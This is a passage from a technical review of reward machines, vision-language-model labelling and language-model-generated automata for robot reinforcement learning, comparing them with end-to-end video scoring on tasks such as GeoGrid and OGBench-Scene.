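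GVL's estimates do not quite meet the guarantee's conditions, so a drop in final success does not contradict it. GVL rates each frame alongside other frames from the same episode, so it can give identical images different values in different episodes. When it does, the potential is no longer a fixed function of the state. Noise also makes it harder to learn from a limited set of recordings, even if the noise averages out in the long run.

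Across all 12 tasks in the three domains, agents trained with GVL's estimates had a lower average success rate on seven, the same rate on four and a higher rate on one (Close+Lock, 0.58 against 0.53). Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the estimates probably do little harm, but they do not raise final success. Producing them took roughly as much GPU time as labelling all the propositions, which doubled the GPU time needed for preparation.

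Parac and Ardon compared RM-VLM with Ground-Compose-Reinforce in online training on GeoGrid. Each method's detector was a small network trained on the same recordings. Ground-Compose-Reinforce used correct labels and progress estimates from offline reinforcement learning. RM-VLM used labels from the VLM and progress estimates from GVL, which a second small network learned to reproduce. The second network always gives the same image the same value, so it meets the condition that GVL's raw estimates break.

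RM-VLM matched Ground-Compose-Reinforce on every GeoGrid task, with and without progress estimates, so replacing the correct labels and learned values with a VLM's answers did not reduce final success. But GeoGrid is an easy test, because the VLM's labels are almost perfect and shaping from the machine alone already works well. Progress estimates mattered most in DrawerWorld, where the agent had to discover how to handle objects. RM-VLM's robot experiments were offline and used recordings that already showed the arm opening drawers and moving the cube, so they don't test whether GVL could guide that kind of exploration.

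### A separate prompt for each stage

*RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) comes closer to such a test. A simulated robot arm has to pick up a red cube, and its dense reward comes from a VLM that compares images with a sentence, in the style of VLM-RM. With a single sentence about the finished task, this reward hardly changes while the gripper is far from the cube. *RMTL* therefore splits the task into three stages, approach, align and grasp, each with its own sentence. At every step, the agent is rewarded only for how well the images match the current stage's sentence, averaged over six camera views.

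At first, a fixed rule selects the stage from the distance between gripper and cube: approach beyond 15 cm, align between 4 and 15 cm, and grasp below 4 cm. In a second phase of training, a small network called the manager selects the stage instead, every three steps. It starts by imitating the rule and then learns from the rewards that follow its choices.

In 1,000 test episodes with random starting positions, the arm grasped the cube about 98% of the time with the manager and never with a single sentence. For the fixed rule, Ateş and colleagues give 94% in their results but 84% in their discussion, so the manager's advantage over it is uncertain. This discrepancy doesn't change the finding that three sentences worked far better than one. Training also started with the gripper near the cube and moved it further away as the agent improved. Ateş and colleagues consider this gradual increase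 in difficulty essential, but they don't report results without it, only how long the agent spent at each difficulty level and how often it succeeded there.

The agent receives the match itself, rescaled to between −1 and 0, rather than the discounted change in it that potential-based shaping would use. The optimal policy could therefore differ from the one for simply lifting the cube. The manager also chooses the sentence that determines its own reward, so it could get more reward by choosing whichever sentence already fits the images best, without helping the arm. A penalty for departing from the fixed rule limits this, and the high success rate suggests that it was not a serious problem here.

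RMTL hardly needs a reward machine's memory, since the distance to the cube shows which stage comes next. But the rule takes that distance from the simulator, and the policy and the manager also receive the cube's exact position. A robot with only a camera would need a detector to tell the stages apart. Ateş and colleagues wrote the sentences and the rule by hand for this one task, and propose that a language model could generate both from an instruction.

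## How language models turn instructions into propositions and automata

Experts wrote most of the machines in the previous sections by hand. A language model can write a machine from a one-sentence instruction, choose the propositions, and program the detectors. This takes only a few queries per task, whereas a detector must process many frames. A designer can therefore use a large model and has time to check its output before training starts.

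### One instruction, two machines

One of the OGBench-Scene tasks is "Close the open drawer and window, then re-engage both locks." Turning this sentence into a reward takes four steps: choosing propositions, writing the machine, defining the detectors and checking the result.

Parac and Ardon have a language model choose the propositions. The prompt describes the scene and includes the instructions for all of the environment's tasks, so that the tasks can share one set of propositions. It limits the model to propositions that the tasks need, and excludes propositions that involve counting and pairs that negate each other.

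The propositions in OGBench-Scene include "drawer open", "window fully open", "drawer unlocked" and "window unlocked". A machine can express "closed" and "locked" only by negating these. But "not fully open" is also true of a half-open window, so no machine built on these propositions can require the window to be completely shut.

When writing the machine, the difficulty is the word "then". It may mean that the robot must close each object before locking that object. In that case two small machines can run in parallel, one for the drawer and one for the window. The drawer's machine is

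- u_0 → u_1 on "drawer closed"
- u_1 → u_A on "drawer closed and locked"

and the window's machine has the same form. But "then" may also mean that the robot must close both objects before it locks either of them. This takes a single joint machine:

- u_0 → u_1 on "both closed and both unlocked"
- u_1 → u_A on "both closed and both locked"

These lists omit the backward edges for a drawer or window that opens again. Suppose the robot finishes with the drawer before it turns to the window:

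| Step | The robot | Drawer machine | Window machine | Joint machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closes the drawer | u_0 → u_1 | u_0 | u_0 |
| 2 | locks the drawer | u_1 → u_A | u_0 | u_0 |
| 3 | closes the window | u_A | u_0 → u_1 | u_0 |
| 4 | locks the window | u_A | u_1 → u_A | u_0 |

The robot has completed the task under the separate machines, but under the joint machine it has earned no reward, even though the scene now matches the instruction exactly. To earn the reward, it would have to release both locks and engage them again. Both versions are formally valid and fit the instruction.

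Whoever writes the prompt often settles such questions for a whole environment at once. Parac and Ardon instruct the model in their prompt to keep two sub-goals in separate machines if neither has to come before the other, which favours the separate machines here. The stricter reading of "red, then green, then blue" in MiniWorld-Pickup also comes from a rule that appears only in that domain's prompt.

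The third step is to define the detectors, either as code that reads the simulator's state or as questions for a VLM. RM-VLM's belief update also needs a label prior, the probability of each label in each machine state, and Parac and Ardon also use the language model to produce this prior. The model first classifies each proposition as a lasting fact or a momentary event. For each lasting fact and each machine state, it then answers whether the proposition is true when the machine reaches that state and whether a single action could change whether it is true.

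| | One action could change it | No single action could change it |
|---|---|---|
| True on arrival | 1 − ε | 1 |
| False on arrival | ε | 0 |

The entries are the prior probabilities that the proposition is true. In 119 of 120 runs, the prior matched one written by experts, and the exception was a formatting error. Parac and Ardon chose ε themselves, setting it to 0.005 for OGBench-Scene and 0.116 for the other two domains because these values reproduce the experts' priors. The test therefore shows that the model answers the yes-or-no questions correctly, but does not show whether it can estimate probabilities.

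### How often the machine is right

Parac and Ardon had Gemma-4-31B, which also labels their images, write machines for their 12 tasks, with ten runs per task. They counted a machine as correct if it was trace-equivalent to a reference machine written by experts, meaning the two accept the same sequences of labels. To check this, they compared the minimal accepting sequences of up to 15 labels, and for Loop, which has no accepting state, the sequences that complete one lap.

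In one version of the test, the model could split a task into several small machines. In another, it had to write a single machine for the whole task. In both, the model was given the reference propositions. In a third version, it could split the task but also had to generate the propositions.

| Domain | Split, given propositions | One piece, given propositions | Split, generated propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
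| GeoGrid | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 |
| OGBench-Scene | 40/40 | 10/40 | 38/40 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | 40/40 | 37/40 | 36/40 |
| All tasks | 120/120 | 87/120 | 114/120 |

Writing the machine in one piece failed in all ten runs on three OGBench-Scene tasks: opening the drawer and the window, closing and locking both, and putting the cube into the drawer with the window open. The robot can do the parts of these tasks in several orders, so a single machine has to cover every combination of stages. If the drawer and the window each have three stages (locked, unlocked, open), there are nine combinations, with forward and backward edges between them.

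Generated propositions can be adequate even if they differ from the reference set. On GeoGrid, the model wrote six propositions, one for each object, instead of propositions for three colours and two shapes. To compare machines across the two vocabularies, Parac and Ardon had the same model express each generated proposition as a formula over the reference ones. In every run, the generated propositions were enough to express the tasks. The six failures were malformed machines, such as ones with two edges that applied to the same label. A program can detect such defects and prompt the model to try again.

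The prompt contributed a lot to the perfect score. One of its design rules is that a repeating task should return to the initial state and give a reward of 1 for each cycle, which is nearly the whole solution to Loop. The GeoGrid prompt lists every possible label and includes a warning that a condition naming only a colour matches two different objects. Someone has to write such notes for every new environment, and the test doesn't show how well the model would do without them.

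Parac and Ardon also did not train any policies on the generated machines. The success rates in earlier sections all come from propositions, machines and label priors written by experts. Success rates should change little if a generated machine is equivalent to the reference machine and uses the same propositions. They are harder to predict with generated propositions, because the VLM would have to answer different questions about the images, and its error rates on those questions are unknown.

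In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues ran a smaller test with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Each model wrote five reward machines for each of the four GeoGrid tasks, and the researchers judged them by hand. The prompts were much more explicit than a one-sentence instruction and left little room for different readings, because they specified the size of each reward, when to give it and when to end the episode. GPT-4o's machines were all correct on three tasks, but on the fourth, Logic, each had one wrong transition. All of o3's machines were correct and had the same structure as the handmade ones.

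### From instruction to trained policy

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained agents with reward machines generated by a language model. The model takes a description of the task and an image of the environment, and produces a reward machine, a Python detector for each proposition, and a short written instruction for each machine state. GPT-4o wrote all of these except in the XLand-MiniGrid experiments, which used open models.

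Two models work in turns. A generator writes a machine with as few states as possible and rewards for intermediate progress. A critic checks it for missing cases, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The critic either approves the machine or lists changes, and the generator revises it. A second generator and critic do the same for the code. A person can take over from the critic in any round.

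In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. After three rounds without human correction, the models arrived at this machine:

- u_0 → u_1 on "has key", with reward 0.2
- u_1 → u_0 on "does not have key", with reward −0.2
- u_1 → u_2 on "door open", with reward 0.3
- u_2 → u_3 on "at goal", with reward 1

ARM-FM's detectors read the simulator's internal state instead of images. The code for "has key" checks a variable that stores what the agent is carrying, and the code for "door open" searches the grid cell by cell for a door whose stored state is open. The prompt lists the variables that the code may use. ARM-FM saves people from having to program detectors, but it still needs privileged access to the simulator's state. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that queries to another model could replace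 the code, but they did not test this.

People had to help revise some of the reward machines. In a task that involves unlocking a door, the models omitted the possibility that the agent might drop the key, and a person asked for the missing edge. In the KeyCorridor task, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On the Meta-World robot tasks, the agent learned to grasp an object without then moving it to its destination, so a person adjusted the sizes of the rewards.

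Each machine state has a written instruction, such as "Pick up a blue key". A text model converts this instruction into a vector, and the policy receives the vector, rather than the state's number, along with its observation. Similar instructions have similar vectors, so what the agent learns about blue keys in one machine can help it with red keys in another. The agent's reward is the sum of the machine's reward and the environment's own reward for completing the task.

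The results come from four environments, with three training runs per experiment:

- **MiniGrid:** Agents with generated machines outperformed the alternatives on DoorKey at every grid size. They also earned near-perfect rewards on three longer tasks, where the same learning algorithm made no progress without a machine, even with a bonus for exploring. A language model that chose the actions itself also failed.
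- **Craftium:** In this three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, the environment pays only for mining a diamond. Agents with the generated machine consistently collected wood, stone, iron and then the diamond. Agents without it made minimal progress. GPT-4o worked out the order of materials without human help.
- **Meta-World:** The machine raised success on most of five robot manipulation tasks. The agent's observations were coordinates rather than camera images.
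- **XLand-MiniGrid:** One policy learned up to ten grid tasks at once and kept a high success rate. Without either the machine's rewards or the vectors for its states, success fell as the number of tasks grew.

The agents without machines were rewarded only at the end, or for exploring. The experiments therefore show that intermediate rewards help a great deal, but not whether a generated machine is as good as one written by an expert.

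Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave a trained XLand-MiniGrid policy a reward machine for a new task with sub-goals similar to those in its training tasks. The policy completed the new task without further training. They show this for two such tasks, which is too few to estimate how often it would work.

A larger test of generation alone had open models of various sizes write reward machines, detector code and state instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the results were correct. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was far more reliable than the small ones. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than detector code, so a model that can plan a task may still be unable to define when each step is done.

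### Translating instructions into temporal logic

A language model can write an LTL formula, which software then converts into an automaton, instead of writing a machine directly. Before today's language models, systems translated ordinary language into temporal logic using grammar rules and fixed sentence patterns, and later using neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas. Both approaches handled unfamiliar wording poorly.

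Large language models made translation more flexible, and three systems from 2023 use them in different ways. Lang2LTL translates navigation commands and connects the places they mention to landmarks in environments it was not trained on. NL2TL replaces the specific propositions in a sentence with placeholders, so it can learn the logical structure separately from the subject matter. With nl2spec, the user can correct the translation of individual parts of a sentence. Parac and Ardon note that such methods handle one instruction at a time and assume that somebody has already chosen the propositions.

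Scores on simple sentences can make these translations look more accurate than they are. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a harder test from 897 randomly generated formulas and 578 rewritten versions of them. Fixed grammar rules turned each formula into English, and three language models paraphrased the result, producing 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula according to Spot, a program for temporal logic.

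The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 67.7% of the sentences right without worked examples in the prompt and 69.0% with them. GPT-5.5 got 62.8% and 66.8%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 44.5% and 46.7%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and their temporal operators more deeply nested.

Most instructions for a robot are much simpler than the hardest of these formulas. The formula for GeoGrid's Safety task contains 12 operators and propositions, with temporal operators nested three deep, while the test includes formulas with up to 80 operators and propositions and up to nine levels of nesting. The test's formulas are also random, so they may not resemble anything a person would ask for. The test scores therefore don't contradict the near-perfect results on GeoGrid, but they suggest that those results won't carry over to long instructions with many conditions.

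Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases as a result. This raised the models' average score by about ten percentage points. In many cases, then, a language model had changed a sentence's meaning while paraphrasing it, before any model tried to translate it.

An automaton generated by a language model can also serve as a suggestion instead of a final specification. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) prompt a model for an automaton and use it to speed up an algorithm that learns the reward machine during training. If the environment gives the agent correct rewards, those rewards can reveal that a suggestion is wrong.

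### What the checks miss

A program can check the form of a machine in a fraction of a second, confirming that no label matches two conflicting edges, that every state on an edge exists and that the agent can reach the accepting state. The machine that Creus Castanyer and colleagues published for Craftium would fail this check because it uses a state missing from its list of states. It also attaches the rewards for stone, iron and the diamond to transitions that don't exist. These are probably printing errors, since agents learned the whole sequence.

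But a reward machine can pass every check of its form and still express the wrong task. In *ARM-FM*'s UnlockToUnlock task, two edges lead from the second-to-last state to the final state. One gives a reward of 0.3 for entering the goal room, and the other gives a reward of 1 for picking up a ball. An agent that enters the room first ends the machine's run and can no longer get the reward of 1. The agents learned the task anyway, probably because the environment also rewarded them for completing it. If the machine had been the only source of reward, as in RM-VLM, they would have had no reason to pick up the ball.

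The rewards need a separate check. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines leave the optimal policy unchanged, provided no loop through the machine has a positive total reward. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but the printed machine for Meta-World does not. It gives 0.2 for approaching an object, 0.4 for grasping it, and −0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state, so each loop adds 0.2. Without discounting, fifteen loops give 3.0, more than the total of 2.9 for moving the object to its destination. Neither the critic nor the person who adjusted the rewards removed this loop, although a standard graph algorithm would find it immediately.

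Trace equivalence is the strictest test of what a machine accepts, but it requires a correct reference machine. It can therefore measure a language model's reliability in advance, but it can't check the machine generated for a new instruction, which has no reference. Comparing accepted sequences also ignores the size of the rewards, so a machine that subtracts 1 for breaking a rule counts as equivalent to one that subtracts nothing. Parac and Ardon's version may also miss other errors. If its "minimal" sequences are those without unnecessary steps, a Safety machine could pass even if it lacked the edges that reject a detour across a triangle.

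References can be wrong as well. The order for Safety is red, blue, green in Li and colleagues' list of tasks, but red, green, blue in the description they gave the language models. A reward machine that is correct for one order gives no reward to an agent that visits each colour once in the other order.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues could use a judging model on 1,000 tasks because it needs no reference. They did not have people check the machines it judged, so its error rate is unknown. The judge may make the same mistake about an instruction as the model that wrote the machine, a particular concern here because the judge belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the models it scored highly.

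Only the person who gave the instruction knows what it meant, but that person may be unable to read a formula. Bayat and colleagues therefore use fixed grammar rules to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Fixed rules carry any mistake in the formula into the English, whereas a language model might hide it. The user may still approve a wrong formula because its translation sounds right. The faulty formula for Loop from an earlier section, □◇(red ∧ ◇(green ∧ ◇blue)), would become something like "always eventually red holds, and eventually green holds, and eventually blue holds". Most people would accept this as a description of the laps, although an agent that circles the triangles in the wrong order also satisfies the formula.

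Users can judge a concrete episode more easily than a formula. A designer could generate several machines from the same instruction, have a program search for a short sequence of labels that some machines accept and others reject, and ask the user whether that episode should count as a success. For "close, then lock", the search would find an episode like the one in the table above, in which the robot locks the drawer while the window is still open. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the machines share.

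## Direct comparisons of structured rewards and end-to-end scoring

Writing propositions, detectors and reward machines is worth the effort only if it produces better policies than having a VLM score the whole episode. Parac and Ardon tested this in their main experiment, using the same recordings and VLM for both approaches.

### Twelve tasks with one VLM

For each of their 12 tasks, Parac and Ardon trained offline agents with rewards from GVL, success detection and a reward machine, and also by behaviour cloning. Gemma-4-31B made every visual judgement. It received the full instruction for GVL and success detection, and questions about single propositions or objects for the reward machine. In success detection, the VLM had to name the first frame at which the whole task was complete, and the agent received its reward at that frame. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions without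 using a reward, so it shows how well an agent can do by copying the recordings alone.

Agents without a reward machine have no machine state that records what they have already done. On GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, where the image doesn't show this either, Parac and Ardon gave these agents a recurrent network to retain information from earlier steps. The table gives success rates with implicit Q-learning for the three reward-based methods, averaged over five training runs. For Loop, it gives the number of laps as a share of the number agents completed with ground-truth labels.

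| Task | Behaviour cloning | GVL | Success detection | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid:** Sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Loop | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| **OGBench-Scene:** Open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
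| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| **MiniWorld-Pickup:** Sequence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Logic | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Safety | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

Averaged over the 12 tasks, agents with a reward machine scored 0.83. Plain imitation and the two video-based rewards all averaged between 0.19 and 0.20, so the video-based rewards added almost nothing to imitation. Their largest gain over imitation was 0.13, for success detection on the task of opening the drawer and the window, where the final image is enough to judge success. Both did worse than imitation on Loop, which suits them badly because no single frame can show that the agent has followed an instruction to keep going round.

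Parac and Ardon repeated the OGBench-Scene tests with flow Q-learning. The reward machine again had the highest success rate on all four tasks, at 0.99, 0.92, 0.61 and 0.47 in the order of the table. The better video-based reward on each task reached 0.73, 0.13, 0.04 and 0.03. On the first task, success detection fell from 0.73 to 0.32 while GVL rose from 0.63 to 0.73, so which video-based reward did better depended on the learning algorithm.

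### How much of the gap memory explains

Unlike a video scorer, a reward machine splits the instruction into small questions and keeps a record of what the agent has done. Parac and Ardon designed their value-order correlation (VOC) tests on GeoGrid to separate the effects of these two differences.

Splitting the "or" task into two questions barely changed GVL's VOC (0.931 to 0.944, each with a standard error of 0.010). Splitting "triangle, then circle" at the triangle raised it from 0.541 to 0.986. The yellow markers, which supply the history without splitting the instruction, gave about three quarters of that increase. GVL's main problem on this grid was therefore the missing history rather than the complexity of the instruction.

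The two tests are not quite equivalent. "Or" is an easy case, so the first test doesn't show that splitting is useless in general. In the second test, the split itself may account for part of the score. If the two parts are joined into a single ranking, every frame after the triangle ranks above every frame before it. With parts of equal length, even random values within each part would give a VOC of about 0.75. Both tests also measure progress estimates on optimal episodes, not the success of trained policies.

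Memory explains much less of the gap on OGBench-Scene. For "Place the cube into the drawer", the current image is enough to judge success, and Gemma-4-31B labelled "cube in drawer" correctly in 99.3% of frames. Agents with the Naive tracker, whose machine had no extra states for preconditions, reached 0.84 on this task. Agents trained with success detection reached 0.02, although both methods needed almost the same label from the VLM.

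Much of this difference may come from how Parac and Ardon obtained the two rewards. Their detector prompts included one reference frame in which the proposition was true and one in which it was false, while the success-detection prompt had none. Success detection also marks only the first success in each recording. OGBench-Scene has 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, so at most 1,000 of the million steps can carry a reward. A reward machine that returns to an earlier state when the cube leaves the drawer can mark every time the cube goes in. Parac and Ardon report the VLM's accuracy on each proposition but not on whole-task verdicts, so it is unclear whether the verdicts were wrong or just too sparse to learn from.

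### A comparison with CLIP rewards

In an appendix to *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared their generated reward machines with a VLM-RM-style reward, which measures how well the current image matches a sentence. For DoorKey, the sentence described an agent that has opened the door and reached the green square. A negative baseline sentence described an agent far from the goal, with no key and no open door.

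Agents trained on this reward made no progress on DoorKey or on two longer MiniGrid tasks, while agents with reward machines solved all three. But this is little evidence for the value of structure, because the reward machines' detectors read the simulator's internal state and so made no visual errors, while CLIP had to recognise a red triangle as an agent and a coloured outline as a door. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suspect that CLIP failed because of these abstract pictures and its weak spatial reasoning. CLIP also scored one image at a time, so the experiment didn't test video scoring. To isolate the effect of the machine, one could have CLIP decide the individual propositions and let the machine track them. If CLIP can't recognise an open door, agents trained this way would probably fail too.

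### Temporal logic in video search

Research on searching long videos offers a cleaner way to separate perception from reasoning. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents NSVS-TL, a system that finds the scenes in a video that satisfy a temporal-logic formula. The formula describes what to look for, and an automaton describes the video, whereas the automaton in a reward machine describes the task.

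An object detector gives a confidence for each proposition in each frame. Calibration converts this into a probability, setting low confidences to 0 and high ones to 1. Each frame then adds a state to the automaton for every possible combination of propositions. For "school-zone sign" and "children", that means up to four states: both, only the sign, only children, or neither. Finally, a model checker, a program that tests whether an automaton satisfies a formula, finds the stretches of video that match.

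The transition probabilities depend only on the new frame, so NSVS-TL treats errors in successive frames as independent. Small probabilities could therefore add up over a long video, as with Independent Belief Updating. Setting confidences below the threshold to 0 keeps them from adding up.

For comparison, Choi and colleagues gave the detections to GPT-4 as text and had it find the matching frames. Both GPT-4 and NSVS-TL start from detector outputs instead of raw video, so the comparison tests only their reasoning. On driving videos from the Waymo and nuScenes collections, temporal logic improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 9–15%. The two methods did about equally well at finding a single event. For "A until B", GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on videos longer than about 1,000 seconds, while NSVS-TL's stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds. GPT-4 is an old model,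 and a current one would probably keep track of much longer lists of detections.

The choice of detector mattered far more than the choice of reasoning method. On "A until B" in the Waymo videos, NSVS-TL's F1 score was 0.83 with the best detector and 0.20 with the worst. Choi and colleagues also compared NSVS-TL with models that process video directly, whose accuracy fell as videos grew longer or queries more complex. Those models differ from NSVS-TL in both perception and reasoning, so the comparison can't show which one caused the difference.

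### Temporal logic in question answering

*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan et al., 2025) uses a similar method to answer questions about videos up to an hour long, such as what a man picked up after he boarded a plane and sat down. A language model turns the question into propositions and a formula. A VLM estimates the probability of each proposition throughout the video, and a model checker finds a segment that satisfies the formula. A second VLM then answers the question from that segment, extended a little where necessary.

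On 228 multiple-choice questions (inferred from the percentages) about what happened before or after another event, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 50.4% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 49.6% to 58.3%. With GPT-4o, it changed 18.4% of all answers (about 42) from wrong to right and 9.7% (about 22) from right to wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On CinePile, a set of questions about films, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 53.7%. Those percentages fit a set of 205 questions, so the gain is six questions and could easily be noise.

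It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from temporal logic. Without NeuS-QA, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o received 32 frames from the whole video, or about one every two minutes for an hour-long video. A shorter segment lets the model examine the relevant part much more closely. Shah and colleagues tested a version in which a VLM judged directly whether each segment was relevant, and its accuracy was only 40.1%. But this version removed both the separate propositions and the formula. Testing the propositions without the formula would have isolated the logic's contribution.

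The published example gives another reason for doubt. The question is what a woman adds as a topping after she pours hot water over granola and spoons yogurt into the bowl. The formula is

(pours water ∧ spoons yogurt) ∧ ◇(places topping)

Under standard temporal logic, this formula requires her to pour and spoon at the same time in the first frame, and it doesn't require the topping to come later. If the system's formulas often look like this, finding frames that contain the right events probably matters more than checking their order. Detection clearly matters. When Shah and colleagues replaced the VLM that detects the propositions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 52.6%, which removed about two thirds of the gain. They also warn that a single missed detection can make the whole formula false.

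This approach is slow because it queries the VLM once for every proposition in every short window of the video. Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *RT-NeuS* that it can take up to 130 times as long as simply prompting a VLM. Their system is up to 13 times faster than the earlier approach and at least as accurate. It uses CLIP to discard irrelevant frames, skips frames that look nearly the same, and processes each image once for all propositions. The two maximum figures suggest that their system may still take about ten times as long as ordinary prompting.

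The CLIP filter would be risky in a reward for a task with a prohibition. RT-NeuS labels every proposition false in the frames that CLIP discards, and Liang and colleagues point out that later stages cannot recover an event missed this way. Such a miss may make one answer wrong in question answering, but if the filter regularly discarded frames showing a violation during training, the violation would go unpenalized and the policy could learn to repeat it.

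### Why understanding a video differs from training a policy

These video results support separating perception from memory, but they are only indirect evidence about rewards. A policy trained online can learn to exploit a system's mistakes, which can't happen with recorded videos.

A reward also has to arrive at the right time. A question-answering system can choose a segment that starts ten seconds early and still give the right answer, but a reward that arrives ten seconds early reinforces whatever the robot was doing then.

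Labelling errors also hurt training. On the task of opening the drawer and the window, agents with the Naive tracker did no better than behaviour cloning, and only the full belief update, with its added machine states, made up for the poor detectors. But training episodes are often much shorter, which can make training an easier test in that respect. A GeoGrid recording averages 47 steps, so a VLM can process every frame, and an advantage from selecting 32 frames out of an hour of video may disappear.

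Unlike a system that answers a question about a video, a policy has to keep choosing actions, and for that it needs a record of what it has already done. A reward machine gives the policy this record, whereas a video scorer gives it only a reward.

### What favours the reward machine

This last difference complicates Parac and Ardon's comparison. Their reward-machine agents received a belief over machine states as input, while the others had to learn what to remember with a recurrent network. The table therefore compares agents that differ in both reward and memory. To separate the two effects, one experiment could train agents on video-based rewards with the machine state as an extra input, and another could train agents on the machine's rewards with only a recurrent network.

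Parac and Ardon also chose tasks that finite automata express well. The GeoGrid tasks come from earlier work on reward machines, and the others involve short lists of objects, orders and prohibitions. These tasks are reasonable for testing whether the method works as intended, but they can't show how often real instructions have this form.

The reward-machine method also used much more human input: expert-written propositions, machines and label priors, and error rates measured against correct labels. The video-based methods used only the instruction and a description of the scene. Automating the experts' part might reduce performance only slightly, given how well a language model did in the separate generation test.

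Some of the expert knowledge may define success. The instruction for Sequence in MiniWorld-Pickup is to pick up the red box, then the green one, then the blue one. The expert-written machine also rejects an agent that picks up a ball along the way, which the instruction does not forbid. If the test judges success by the machine's rules, a video scorer that accepts such an episode is marked wrong under a rule it was never given. In the same domain, success detection received only every eighth frame, while the detectors received all of them.

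Stronger baselines exist. Parac and Ardon cite RoboReward, a model trained to score robot videos, but did not test it. Its scores describe the final state, so it would probably fail on GeoGrid's Sequence, but it could plausibly do well at putting a cube into a drawer. They also did not test VITA, although its developers, Ziakas and Russo, are co-authors of RM-VLM. VITA processes frames in order and retains traces of earlier ones, so it would more directly test whether a video scorer with memory can close the gap. A larger VLM might also judge whole episodes better than Gemma-4-31B does.

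The experiment with a second learning algorithm shows that the advantage does not depend on implicit Q-learning. It is not an independent replication, because the same team ran it with the same detectors and recordings. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* reports the only other comparison of trained policies on tasks of this kind. Structured rewards also did better there, but the end-to-end reward model had few or no completed tasks to learn from. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that explicit memory helps on tasks with hidden history. The gap of 0.83 to 0.19 would probably be smaller if both methods received equal human effort and the video scorers were better.

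### Cost and diagnosis

Which approach takes less compute depends on the number of tasks. Labelling five propositions on OGBench-Scene took about 70 GPU-hours, or 14 per proposition. If a whole-task query takes about as long as a query about one proposition, scoring the recordings for one task would also take about 14 GPU-hours. Video scoring would then need a fifth of the compute for a single task and the same amount for five tasks. Beyond five, a reward machine would need less because it can reuse the stored labels. A new task that needs a new proposition requires one more round of queries, as does any new task for a video scorer.

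The human work required follows a similar pattern. Before the first task, a reward machine needs reference frames, some correct labels and a check of the machine itself. Later tasks can reuse the frames and labels. A video scorer can start from a sentence describing the task. After training, a policy trained on the video scores no longer needs the scorer, while a policy that takes the machine state as input needs working detectors for as long as the robot operates.

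Reward machines are much easier to debug. Researchers can replay a failed episode, find the first step where the tracked state is wrong, and look at the image that caused the error. They can also replace one component at a time. On Close+Lock, such tests showed that both the detectors and the learning algorithm contributed to the low success rate.

There is no equivalent procedure for success detection's 0.02 on the cube task. Comparing the VLM's verdicts with the actual outcomes would show how often it was wrong, but not whether it failed to detect the cube, misinterpreted the instruction or failed to track the order. Some scorers, such as SOLE-R1, explain their judgements in writing. A person can inspect the explanation, but it may not match what determined the score.

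### Tasks that suit video scoring

Video scoring should do better on tasks where success is a matter of degree, such as folding a shirt neatly or arranging flowers. A robot could meet every true-or-false condition a designer set for the sleeves and still leave the shirt crumpled.

End-to-end scoring also suits events that can't be identified from a single frame. Choi and colleagues note that their frame-by-frame detectors can find a man on a horse but struggle with a man falling from one. A detector that receives several frames can handle some of these events, as the pickup detector for MiniWorld does, but someone has to foresee which events matter and describe how each one looks.

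End-to-end scoring also suits short tasks with a visible result, especially if the robot already has some skill. RoboReward's scores improved a real robot arm at opening a drawer, a single task in which a reward machine would have almost nothing to track. End-to-end scoring also suits an instruction that a person will give only once, because writing and checking propositions could take longer than judging the robot's attempts by hand.

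Many household instructions combine both kinds of task. In "fold the shirt, then put it in the drawer", a video scorer could rate the folding while a reward machine enforces the order of the two steps. The machine would still need the proposition "the shirt is folded", which a threshold on the video score could supply.
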